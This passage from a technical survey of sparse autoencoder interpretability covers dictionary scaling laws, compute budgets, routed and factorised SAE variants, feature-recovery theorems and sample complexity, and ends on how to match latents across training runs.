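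The constant 0.09 is the error that remains no matter how much compute a team uses. Gao and colleagues had no firm reason to expect this minimum error, but including it made their formulas fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which a dictionary can barely compress.

### Width and sparsity together

The error at convergence depends on both the number of latents n and the number active per token k. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

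L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

With n = 65,536 and k = 32, the first term is 0.246 and the second is 0.199, so the normalised MSE is 0.445. The table gives three more cases and the limit for an infinitely wide dictionary.

| Number of latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.445 | 0.362 |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.336 |
| No limit | 0.199 | 0.177 |

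Doubling the width lowers the first term by 11% when k is 32 and by 14% when k is 128, so extra latents help more when each token can use more of them. Quadrupling k reduces the error much more than doubling the width does, but it also makes each token's code longer and harder to read. The formula holds only while k is far below d, because d independent directions can reconstruct any activation.

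The two fits give different floors. The second term of the joint law falls to 0.09 only when k reaches about 360,000, far outside the range where the law applies. The runs therefore don't determine the floor well, and we shouldn't treat either number as a measurement of noise in GPT-4.

### Tokens to convergence

Wider dictionaries also need more training tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens grew as about n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 Small, where n is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, ten times as many latents need 10^0.65, or about 4.5, times as many tokens. Each token also takes ten times as much compute, so total compute grows by a factor of about 45. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million, a factor of 128, takes 23 times as many tokens and 3,000 times as much compute.

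Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break down, because the number of examples per latent would otherwise approach zero. With k fixed, every tenfold increase in width cuts the average number of examples per latent to 45% of what it was. If the number of tokens had to grow in proportion to n, ten times the latents would take 100 times the compute. The exponent might stay very slightly below 1, because an infinitely wide TopK dictionary with their initialisation reconstructs perfectly before any training, but they don't expect this to matter at realistic sizes. Their largest dictionary never converged, so we can't tell from it whether the trend had already broken down.

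Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with k = 32 on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture. The larger the subject model, the more latents it took to reach the same error, and the more slowly the error fell as they added latents. Moving to a larger model therefore requires a larger d and a larger n, and the larger n also requires more tokens.

### When one feature takes up many latents

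A falling error would be easier to interpret if each new latent captured a new feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when new latents don't capture new features. A feature manifold is a multi-dimensional feature whose values form a continuous shape, such as a circle.

Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as allocating a fixed number of latents among features. Feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, receives nᵢ latents, and contributes a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when present. The best dictionary minimises the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ). To split the loss by feature, they assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. They acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

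If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent removes all of a feature's reducible loss. The best dictionary with n latents then gives one to each of the n most frequent features. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), the total reducible loss falls as n^−α. This is a power law like the ones researchers observe, and it arises with every latent capturing a new feature.

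Now suppose that every feature is a manifold and that its loss falls gradually, as nᵢ^−β, when more latents tile it. At the best allocation, an extra latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes. The gain for feature i is proportional to pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β), so

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If α is smaller than β, then γ is below 1, and the number of features found grows in proportion to n. If α is larger than β, then γ is above 1, and the sum of i^−γ over all features is finite. The most frequent feature then keeps a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary is, and the number of features found grows only as n^(1/γ). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a tenfold increase in latents increases the number of features found fivefold.

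A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most frequent feature a manifold whose loss falls slowly, and left the others as single directions with α = 0.5. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, so about 97% of its latents went to the manifold. Its loss still followed a smooth power law, so a good scaling curve doesn't show that a dictionary is finding new features.

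Whether this happens in real SAEs depends on α and on the shape of real manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, and for some spheres the loss had not levelled off even with 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength can vary, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. They consider the varying distance more realistic and say this result is probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause a problem.

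Their evidence from trained dictionaries also shows little sign of tiling in language models. Latents that tile a low-dimensional shape should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, but few did in the Gemma Scope SAEs. One dictionary of 262,000 latents contained a small group with nearly identical neighbours, but those neighbours were dead, so the SAE was not using them to represent anything. In an SAE on the image classifier Inception v1, a meaningful share of latents had very similar neighbours, though these could simply be duplicates.

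The estimate of α is less convincing. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency and found that frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but by their own definition the exponent is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and γ less than 1 for any β. Taken at face value, these slopes suggest the harmless case, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. The slopes are weak evidence either way, because they cover only latents ranked from 100 to 10,000, and tiling would itself flatten the curve by dividing a common feature among many rarer latents.

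### The cost of covering a whole model

The scaling laws above concern one dictionary at one place in the network. A model with 32 layers has 32 versions of the residual stream, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. Suites such as Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen Scope cover many of these sites. Llama Scope contains 256 SAEs, with four kinds of dictionary at two widths (32,768 and 131,072) for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind trained dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. These dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total, compared with about 44 billion in the models themselves.

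Although these suites are broad, each of their dictionaries has fairly few latents. The 256 dictionaries in Llama Scope have about 21 million latents in total, only a quarter more than the single dictionary in our budget.

The table gives the estimated compute for training dictionaries on the residual stream at every layer and both widths. With ideal sparse kernels, training a dictionary takes about one dense multiplication per token, or 2 × n × d operations. Pretraining a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10²³ operations. The estimates leave out the compute for generating activations, which is small by comparison for the wide dictionaries.

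| Dictionary at each of 32 layers | Training tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 latents, sparse kernels | 8 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.04% |
| 16.8 million latents, sparse kernels | 40 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 24% |
| 16.8 million latents, no sparse kernels | 40 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 150% |

If a team made the wide dictionaries another eight times wider and the number of tokens grew as n^0.65, the compute required would rise 31-fold, to more than seven times that of pretraining. The compute required thus depends mostly on how many latents each layer needs, which nobody knows. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Anthropic's researchers that orders of magnitude more features remain to be found in Claude 3 Sonnet, even after a dictionary with 34 million latents.

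Actual compute use can be much higher than the first row suggests. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute for Gemma Scope. Most of their SAEs were narrow, but the total was high because they trained many at each site.

Some suites also include transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its latents describe what the block computes. Researchers can use them to trace how one latent leads to another. A transcoder for one layer has about the same number of parameters as an SAE of equal width. A cross-layer transcoder has many more, because its latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A 32-layer model needs 32 encoder matrices and 528 decoder matrices, compared with 64 matrices in total for separate transcoders. Sparse kernels keep the extra computation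 small, since only the active latents contribute to the outputs, but the parameters still take up almost nine times as much memory.

A crosscoder learns a single set of latents for several layers or several models, with separate encoder and decoder directions for each. Over 32 layers, it has as many parameters as 32 SAEs of the same width. If features persist from layer to layer, it can still save work by being narrower, because a feature present in ten layers would take up ten latents in separate SAEs but only one in a crosscoder.

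### Sending each token to a smaller dictionary

Even with sparse kernels, the encoder needs one dense multiplication per token. Mudide and colleagues reduce this computation with the Switch SAE, which they based on mixture-of-experts language models, where each token passes through only some of the network's parts.

A Switch SAE divides its n latents among m smaller SAEs, called experts. A router, a small linear layer followed by a softmax, computes a probability for each expert from each activation. Only the expert with the highest probability encodes and decodes the activation. The Switch SAE multiplies that expert's output by its probability so that the router receives a gradient during training.

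Without a penalty, a router might send most tokens to a few experts. Mudide and colleagues therefore add a penalty of m times the sum of fᵢPᵢ, where m is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. The penalty is 1 when the tokens are spread evenly and m when the router sends them all to one expert with probability 1.

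Without sparse kernels, training an ordinary TopK SAE takes about 6 × 2nd operations per token. A Switch SAE takes

6 × (md + 2nd/m).

The first term is the router's computation, which is usually negligible. With 16.8 million latents, a width of 4,096 and 64 experts, total computation falls by a factor of almost exactly 64. For a batch of 131,072 tokens, the memory for the scores falls by the same factor, from 4.4 TB to 69 GB, but the dictionary takes up as much memory as before.

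Mudide and colleagues tested this mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using about 820 million tokens. Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, but needed more latents. A Switch SAE that uses the same compute per token as a TopK SAE has m times as many latents, and it had lower error at every level of sparsity. It was consistently worse when both had the same number of latents.

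The table compares dictionaries of equal width with eight experts and k = 64. "Loss recovered" measures how well the subject model predicts text when it uses the reconstruction. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is the score when the activation is replaced with zeros.

| Site | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
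| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

Mudide and colleagues conclude that routing does little harm on the residual stream and more on the attention and MLP outputs. The difference between sites is smaller when measured by unexplained variance, which rises by roughly 15 to 20% on the residual stream and 22 to 28% on the other two. The effect on the residual stream looks small partly because both methods explain nearly all of the variance there.

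The main reason for the loss is probably duplication, since features can't be divided into groups that never occur together. French text may be about cooking, law or football, and if those subjects go to different experts, each expert needs its own latent for French. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of latents had a near-duplicate (another direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9), while the TopK SAEs had none. Each copy also learns from only some of the tokens that contain the feature, which would be a further disadvantage for rare features.

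The latents were about as interpretable as those of a TopK SAE with the same compute per token. At equal width, a language model that read the latents' descriptions was better at recognising text that activated them, but it also wrongly flagged more text that did not. Mudide and colleagues suspect that duplicated common features explain both results. They did not test whether duplicates make it harder to steer the model or trace its computations. For example, switching off a latent for French might leave copies of it active in other experts.

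Routing would probably be most useful for very wide dictionaries, because each expert could run on its own processor in a large cluster, and the gap between Switch and TopK at equal width narrowed as the dictionaries grew. But the largest run in these tests was far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and the comparisons are based on operation counts, which may not match training time.

### Using the subject model's own router

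Many recent language models are themselves mixtures of experts, so they already have a router. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) use that router to select parts of the SAE's dictionary. They studied one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which sends each token to eight of 128 experts. Each expert gets its own dictionary of 512 latents. For each token, the SAE scores only the dictionaries of the eight chosen experts, which contain 4,096 of the 65,536 latents, and keeps up to 32 latents.

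After 10 million tokens, this SAE explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. A control with the same number of latents, which scored all 65,536 latents without using the expert's identity, explained only 48.1%. When Bistras and Johnson shuffled the link between experts and dictionaries for every text, the figure dropped to 38.7%. Using the expert's identity therefore helps, partly because each expert can write only into a 704-dimensional subspace of the model's 2,816 dimensions, and an SAE that uses this information can specialise in that subspace.

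Training took 10 to 12% longer than it did for the wide control, even though the model scored only a sixteenth as many latents. Bistras and Johnson have not established why. They also haven't compared the model's router with a learned one like the Switch SAE's, or checked whether the latents are interpretable. Ten million tokens is very little training, and the wide control might catch up with more. Bistras and Johnson disclose as a weakness that they knew the results for their own design before they trained the controls.

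### Building latents from shared parts

Another way to shrink the encoder is to compute many scores from a smaller number of measurements. KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, divides the dictionary into h groups called heads. Each head takes a measurements u₁ to uₐ and b further measurements v₁ to v_b of the activation, and every pair defines one latent. Its strength before the TopK step is

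√(uᵢvⱼ) if both measurements are positive, and 0 otherwise.

A latent can therefore be active only if both of its parts are, so it may have a single meaning even when its parts are polysemantic. In one head, for instance, a single measurement responded to the suffix "-like", spiritual ideas and words for regions. When the software combined it with a measurement for directions and regions, the resulting latent responded only to words for regions.

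The h heads produce n = hab latents but need only h(a + b) encoder rows, so the encoder's dense multiplication shrinks by a factor of ab/(a + b). With a = b = 4, each head uses eight rows to produce 16 latents, which halves the encoder's work. The decoder still keeps a separate direction for every latent, so the dictionary's total parameter count falls by only a quarter.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, Kurochkin and colleagues could cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% while the explained variance fell by less than 1%. At some of the layers they tested, KronSAE fully matched a TopK SAE only when a, the number of measurements of the first kind in each head, was 1. This setting saves nothing, because a head with b measurements of the second kind then needs b + 1 rows to produce b latents. KronSAE also worked less well with JumpReLU, lowering the explained variance from 0.813 to 0.790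 at 32 active latents.

The latents also seem to improve. Descriptions of them predicted their activity better as *a* increased. KronSAE also tended to reduce feature absorption, a failure in which a specific latent, such as one for the word "lion", stops a more general one, such as one for words starting with L, from activating. These improvements make KronSAE attractive even where the saving is small.

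It is unclear whether factorising would help much with a very wide dictionary, because the tests stopped at 65,536 latents and a = 8, and mostly used 250 million tokens. Larger values of a and b would save more computation but force more latents to share each measurement. Factorising can also be combined with routing. A Switch SAE with KronSAE encoders matched an ordinary Switch SAE in most settings and sometimes did better, with less computation per expert.

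### One dictionary for several models or layers

Training a dictionary is only part of the work. Researchers also have to describe its latents, and they normally start again for each subject model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains one set of latents for four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The aim is for each latent to mean the same thing in all four.

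The models have different tokenizers, so the method first cuts each text into pieces that end at the same place for every model. The models also have different widths, so each has its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, the method rescales each model's latent strengths to a common length so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate. It then adds the strengths up across models and selects the k latents with the highest totals. In the other half, it selects latents using one randomly chosen model and applies that selection to all four, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with a single model. An extra loss term trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activation from the other models' latent strengths.

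A shared SAE reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately than separate SAEs. On average, separate SAEs explained 83.1% of the variance, and the shared one explained 80.3% when each model chose its latents alone. Ognev and colleagues describe this as keeping 96.6% of the original quality. The effect on the subject models' predictions was larger. When reconstructions replaced the real activations, the predictions shifted, as measured by KL divergence, 20% more with the shared SAE than with separate ones on average, and 66% more for Qwen3. A crosscoder trained on the same four models explained only 57.4% of the variance.

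The shared dictionary saves no parameters, because every model, including one added later, still needs a full encoder and decoder. Ognev and colleagues can add a new model by training its encoder and decoder to match the latents that the original models select, while keeping the meaning of each latent fixed. This takes much the same kind of training as a separate SAE, but the existing descriptions of the latents can be reused. The saving is therefore largest where describing and checking latents takes more resources than training them.

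Real savings in parameters require several sites to use the same weights. A separate method with the same name, *SharedSAE* (2026), does this for an image generator, which produces a picture by removing noise in many steps. One encoder and one decoder with 10,240 latents serve four blocks of the network at every step. Small learned offsets that depend on the block and the step correct for differences in the activations. The blocks can share weights because their activations have the same width, but sharing works only to the extent that a concept keeps roughly the same direction in each block. A language model's residual stream also has the same width at every layer. A single dictionary for all 32 layers in our example would need 1/32 of the parameter memory of separate dictionaries, but a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer would need several latents or go missing at some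 layers.

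## How many activations does it take to find a feature?

A dictionary that takes less compute is useful only if the activations contain enough information to determine its latents. Sometimes several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, however many a team collects. In other cases, only one dictionary would fit given enough data, but that would take more activations than anyone can process.

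Sample complexity is the number of activations a method needs to come within a chosen error of the right dictionary, with a chosen probability. It is separate from identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its latents.

### What the classical theorems assume

Mathematicians proved several recovery theorems before anyone applied SAEs to language models. These theorems all assume that each activation is a sum of k directions from an unknown dictionary.

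In 2015, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer studied the conditions under which only one dictionary can fit the data. Their main condition is that no two codes with k active latents produce the same activation, which holds if any 2k directions are linearly independent. If this condition is met and there are enough activations, any dictionary that reproduces them using k latents for each activation must be the original. Klindt and colleagues rely on this result in their argument that sparse coding can recover a network's features. The condition is mild, but the number of activations that the theorem shows to be enough grows with the number of possible sets of k latents, which is enormous for a wide dictionary.

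Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright proved in 2012 that far fewer activations are enough for a complete dictionary, which has exactly d linearly independent directions. They assume that each latent is active at random, independently of the others. Their result doesn't cover superposition, which requires more features than dimensions.

Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra gave an algorithm in 2013 for dictionaries with more than d directions. The dictionary must be incoherent, meaning that no two directions have an inner product larger than μ/√d, where μ is a small number. The sets of active latents must also be close to random.

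| Theorem | Active latents allowed | At d = 4,096, ignoring constants | Activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | d/2 | 2,048 | Grows with the number of sets of k latents |
| Spielman, Wang and Wright, uniqueness | Proportional to d | Thousands | d log d, or about 34,000 |
| Spielman, Wang and Wright, algorithm | √d | 64 | d² log² d, or about 1.2 billion |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | √d/(μ log d) | 8 if μ = 1 | Polynomial in n |

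### Where the square root of d comes from

Arora, Ge and Moitra's algorithm compares activations in pairs. Two activations that share a latent should have an unusually large inner product, so the algorithm links pairs with large inner products and looks for groups in which nearly every pair is linked. The members of a group should all share one latent, and the algorithm estimates that latent's direction from them.

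Suppose every active latent has strength 1. A shared latent then adds 1 to the inner product of two activations. But each of the k latents in one activation also overlaps slightly with each of the k in the other, which adds k² small terms. Two random directions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d, positive or negative, so these terms partly cancel and their sum is typically about k/√d in size. With d = 4,096, this interference is about 0.16 for k = 10, 1 for k = 64 (as large as the shared latent's contribution) and 4.7 for k = 300.

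Very wide dictionaries lower the limit further. Among 16.8 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest pairs have an inner product of about 0.13. That makes μ about 8, which lowers the limit in the last row of the table from about eight active latents to about one.

Real dictionaries use many more. In the three dictionaries of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the average number of active latents per token was below 300. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude 3 Sonnet's width, d, but √d reaches 300 only when d is 90,000. The count is an imperfect measure of how many features are active, because it depends on the L1 penalty and includes very weak activations. It could also be too low, since the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

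The √d limit does not apply to every method. Ju Sun, Qing Qu and Wright proved in 2015 that an efficient algorithm can recover a complete dictionary even when k is proportional to d. The limit is also less strict once the dictionary is known. According to the compressed sensing result that Klindt and colleagues use, the feature strengths can be recovered if d exceeds a constant times k log(n/k). For 300 active latents out of 16.8 million, k log(n/k) is about 3,300, so a d of 4,096 is large enough only if the constant is smaller than about 1.25.

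Klindt and colleagues' argument has another gap. Its first step is that a trained network represents the underlying variables linearly, but the theorem behind that step assumes there are as many variables as dimensions. They acknowledge that this assumption excludes superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check recovery guarantees separately for each distribution of features and each inference method.

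### A recovery proof for sparse autoencoders

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first proof that an SAE training algorithm recovers every feature. Their algorithm, bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's threshold until the latent is active on a chosen share of tokens. The proof covers a simplified version with fixed thresholds, in which the latents' outputs are so small that the latents don't affect one another's training.

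The theorem assumes that each activation contains a small, constant number of features and that the features' directions are random. It also assumes that features have similar frequencies and rarely occur together. Among the tokens that contain one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n.

For 16.8 million features, the limit of 1/√n is 1/4,096. Suppose 1% of the training text is in French, and that French is independent of every other feature. The French feature is then present on 1% of every other feature's tokens, about 40 times the limit. Related features exceed the limit by even more, since a feature for animals might be present on every token that has a feature for dogs. Frequencies also vary widely, with some features occurring in a large share of all text and others once in many millions of tokens.

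Chen and colleagues tested the co-occurrence limit on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active at a time. The share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/16, which is 1/√n for n = 256 features. The limit therefore seems to matter in practice, at least for this algorithm, and not only in the proof.

The requirement on dictionary width, however, is much stricter than it needs to be. If three features are active at equal strength, the theorem requires at least about n^2.5 latents for n features, or a million for 256 features. The simulations needed far fewer, and the co-occurrence test used 2,048. The proof leaves out the fact that in ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, that feature's contribution is missing from the error that trains the other latents, so they tend to learn something else.

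### When the dictionary is right but the codes differ

Theorems about true features are hard to test on a language model. The criterion in *Taming Polysemanticity* is whether the learned directions match those features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets a stricter ideal, which also requires the latents' strengths to equal those of the true features on every input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a weaker standard that researchers can check. Under this standard, an SAE is nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data must end with almost the same dictionary and codes.

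They prove that two encoders with the same dictionary can disagree about which latents are active. Suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with two latents active at a time. The input (1.6, 0.8) is the first direction plus the third, each at strength 1. It is also 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Both codes are exact and equally sparse.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that an SAE is nearly identifiable under several conditions. These are the main ones:

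- The reconstruction error is close to zero.
- For any two activations in the data, the directions used by either one are close to perpendicular.
- For every latent, some pairs of activations have that latent in common and no other.

Features in a hierarchy violate the last condition. If a dictionary has latents for dogs and for animals, any two activations that share the dog latent also share the animal latent. The error condition isn't met either. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the SAEs left 15–18% of the activations' squared length unexplained.

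To match the theory more closely, Nelson and colleagues allowed negative strengths, added a penalty on overlap between directions, and replaced the one-step encoder with five thresholding steps. They first tried this on synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Of all the latents active in either of two runs on the same input, 99.7% were active in both, compared with 11% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Each input had 40 active latents, more than √768 (about 28), so k can exceed √d in practice if the data are favourable. These data were favourable because they had no noise and each direction was active about 800,000 times during training.

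On Pythia-160M, the same design agreed on only 37.5% of active latents, slightly less than the TopK SAE's 39.8%, although it reconstructed the activations better. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation difficulties. Another possible cause is that a language model's features don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, in which case better optimisation would not be enough.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

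The theorems give little information about features that occur at very different rates, as features in text do. The best evidence on these comes from Anthropic's search for particular concepts in its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt about a concept, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Sonnet describe each latent. A person then judged whether any description specifically named the concept.

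Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To see which concepts get latents, they checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had latents and rare ones usually did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

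A dictionary had a 50% chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, this is roughly once per 12 million tokens. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live latents made the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincide.

Zipf's law may explain the rule. Under this law, the i-th most common item in a collection occurs about 1/i times as often as the most common one. If a dictionary with n live latents covers the n most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/n.

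A dictionary can still carry information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The frequency estimates are rough because they count appearances of a word, so they include uses of "lead" that don't refer to the metal. The SAEs were trained on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of too few examples for the SAE from that of too few examples for Sonnet.

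### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

By Anthropic's rule, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If each feature must appear some fixed number of times in the training data, the data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. Our budget has about 2,400 tokens per latent. At that ratio, a billion latents would need 2.4 trillion tokens. With ideal sparse kernels, training on a single layer would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 30 times as many as pretraining Llama-3.1-8B.

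Suppose a team stays with 40 billion tokens, which contain about 40 examples of the concept. Even if the team knew where those examples were, they might not be enough to find the concept's direction accurately. Say that 100 features of equal strength are active on each token, in nearly perpendicular directions. The concept then accounts for 1% of the activation's squared length. If the other features vary independently, averaging 40 examples gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the concept's direction is about 0.54. Reaching 0.9 takes about 420 examples.

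An SAE can do better, because its other latents already explain most of the activation. If they remove 80% of what the other features contribute, 40 examples give a similarity of 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes about 85 examples. These estimates are still optimistic, because the 40 mentions may come from a handful of documents, where the same other features recur and don't average out. The SAE also has to find which 40 of the 40 billion tokens belong together.

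The training procedure also makes this concept harder to learn. With batches of 131,072 tokens, an example appears about once every 7,600 steps. Even a perfect latent for the concept has only a 1% chance of firing in any window of 10 million tokens, so it would count as dead under the usual rule for about 99% of the run.

### Learning subspaces instead of directions

Multi-dimensional features can also take more examples to learn when a dictionary splits them up. If it divides the days of the week among many latents, each latent learns from only some of the tokens that mention a day. Dalili and Mahdavi avoid this with the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), which arranges its directions in groups. The encoder computes one number for each direction, keeps the few groups whose numbers form the longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. An active group can use all its directions, so splitting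 a feature that fits in one group doesn't improve sparsity. A penalty on the singular values of each group's combined encoder and decoder shrinks the dimensions that the group doesn't need.

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that this could reduce the amount of data required. They start with a fixed dictionary of n single directions, of which only the closest is active on each activation. For every latent to be active at least once with probability 1 − δ, the number of activations must be at least

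(n − 1) log(n(1 − δ)/δ),

which grows as n log n. The logarithm appears because the last few latents take a long time to turn up. With 16.8 million latents and δ = 5%, the bound is about 330 million activations, less than 1% of a 40-billion-token run. This is a very low bar, however. It is only attainable when all latents are equally common, and one example is rarely enough to learn from. A latent that fires once per billion tokens needs 3 billion tokens for a 95% chance of firing even once.

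The other half of the comparison concerns a feature that fills a sphere of radius t in a q-dimensional subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that

128 q² log(2d/δ) t²/ε²

activations are enough to estimate the subspace to within a distance ε. The number of single directions needed to cover the same sphere grows at least as fast as (t/ε)^(q−1), so for large q the subspace should need much less data. The table applies both formulas with d = 4,096, δ = 5% and ε equal to a tenth of the radius.

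| Dimensions of the feature | Single directions needed | Activations to reach every direction | Activations sufficient for the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | At least 86 | 615,000 |
| 8 | At least 34 million | At least 690 million | 9.8 million |

The formulas clearly favour subspaces for the eight-dimensional feature but not for the circle. But the figure of 615,000 is far too high. The theorem assumes that the activations contain one feature and no noise, in which case any two activations that point along different lines determine the plane exactly. In a real model, dozens of other features are active on the same token, and the difficulty is working out which part of the activation belongs to which feature. Dalili and Mahdavi leave recovering features from such mixtures to future work.

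Their experiments do show that groups can keep a multi-dimensional feature together. On GPT-2 Small, they compared SASA with several standard SAEs with the same number of directions (24,576). The standard SAEs used 120 latents per token, and SASA used 20 groups of six. The table compares SASA with BatchTopK. Full absorption measures how often feature absorption switches off all the main latents for a word's first letter. Member prediction measures how well up to six numbers from the code identify, for example, the weekday a text mentions.

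| Measure | BatchTopK | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Member prediction | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 87.7% | 83.2% |

SASA is better at keeping related values together, but its reconstructions do about four times as much damage to the model's predictions. Its groups are also harder to describe, perhaps because each one covers several related things. In Mistral-7B, one group arranges the months in a ring. Removing that group's subspace from the activation lowered the model's probability of naming a month next from 86% to 41%, while removing a random subspace had no effect.

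All the methods in the GPT-2 comparison were trained on 300 million tokens, so the results don't show whether SASA needs less data. SASA also doesn't help with a rare feature that has a single direction, because there are no pieces to reunite.

### Training on one subject

A more direct way to get examples of a rare feature is to choose text in which it occurs more often. A biological concept that occurs once per billion tokens of web text might occur once per 100,000 tokens in biology textbooks. Ten million tokens of textbooks would contain 100 examples, compared with 40 in 40 billion tokens of web text.

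Small-scale tests on Gemma 2B suggest that the benefit depends on how the textbooks are used. The tests started with a general dictionary trained on web text, which was 16 times as wide as the activations. Each subject, such as high-school biology or college mathematics, had 1 to 10 million tokens of textbook text.

| Approach | Effect on the model's predictions for the subject | Latents |
|---|---|---|
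| Continue training the general dictionary on the textbooks | Slightly better than the third approach | Almost unchanged, with the same most-activating examples |
| Train a small dictionary on the textbooks alone | Slightly better than the third approach | More common in web text and less specific to the subject |
| Train a small dictionary on the general dictionary's errors | Slightly worse | Rarer in web text, less like existing latents and more specific to the subject |

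The third approach seems best for finding rare features, because the general dictionary already handles grammar and other common patterns, which leaves the small dictionary's latents free for the rest. The evidence is thin. It comes from one layer of one model, and two people subjectively rated how specific the latents were, without knowing which dictionary each latent came from.

Specialised text also has disadvantages. The SAE's fixed offset may absorb a feature that is present on every training token, such as "this is about biology". Features within a subject occur together more often than they do in general text, which makes them harder to separate. The dictionary covers only that subject, so a team would need to know in advance which subjects matter and find enough text about each. That could be difficult for deception or bioweapons. More examples also help only if the model being studied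 has a feature for the concept, and it may never have formed one if it rarely encountered the concept in training.

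## Do two training runs find the same features?

More examples make a feature easier to learn, but the finished dictionary can still depend on its random initialization. Comparing two runs on the same activations shows how large this effect is, without requiring a list of the true features.

### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 of one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 of another. Researchers match latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest rule, best match, pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second. One-to-one matching pairs every latent with a different counterpart and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems.

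The two rules can disagree even when each dictionary has only two latents:

| Cosine similarity | Run B, latent 1 | Run B, latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Run A, latent 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

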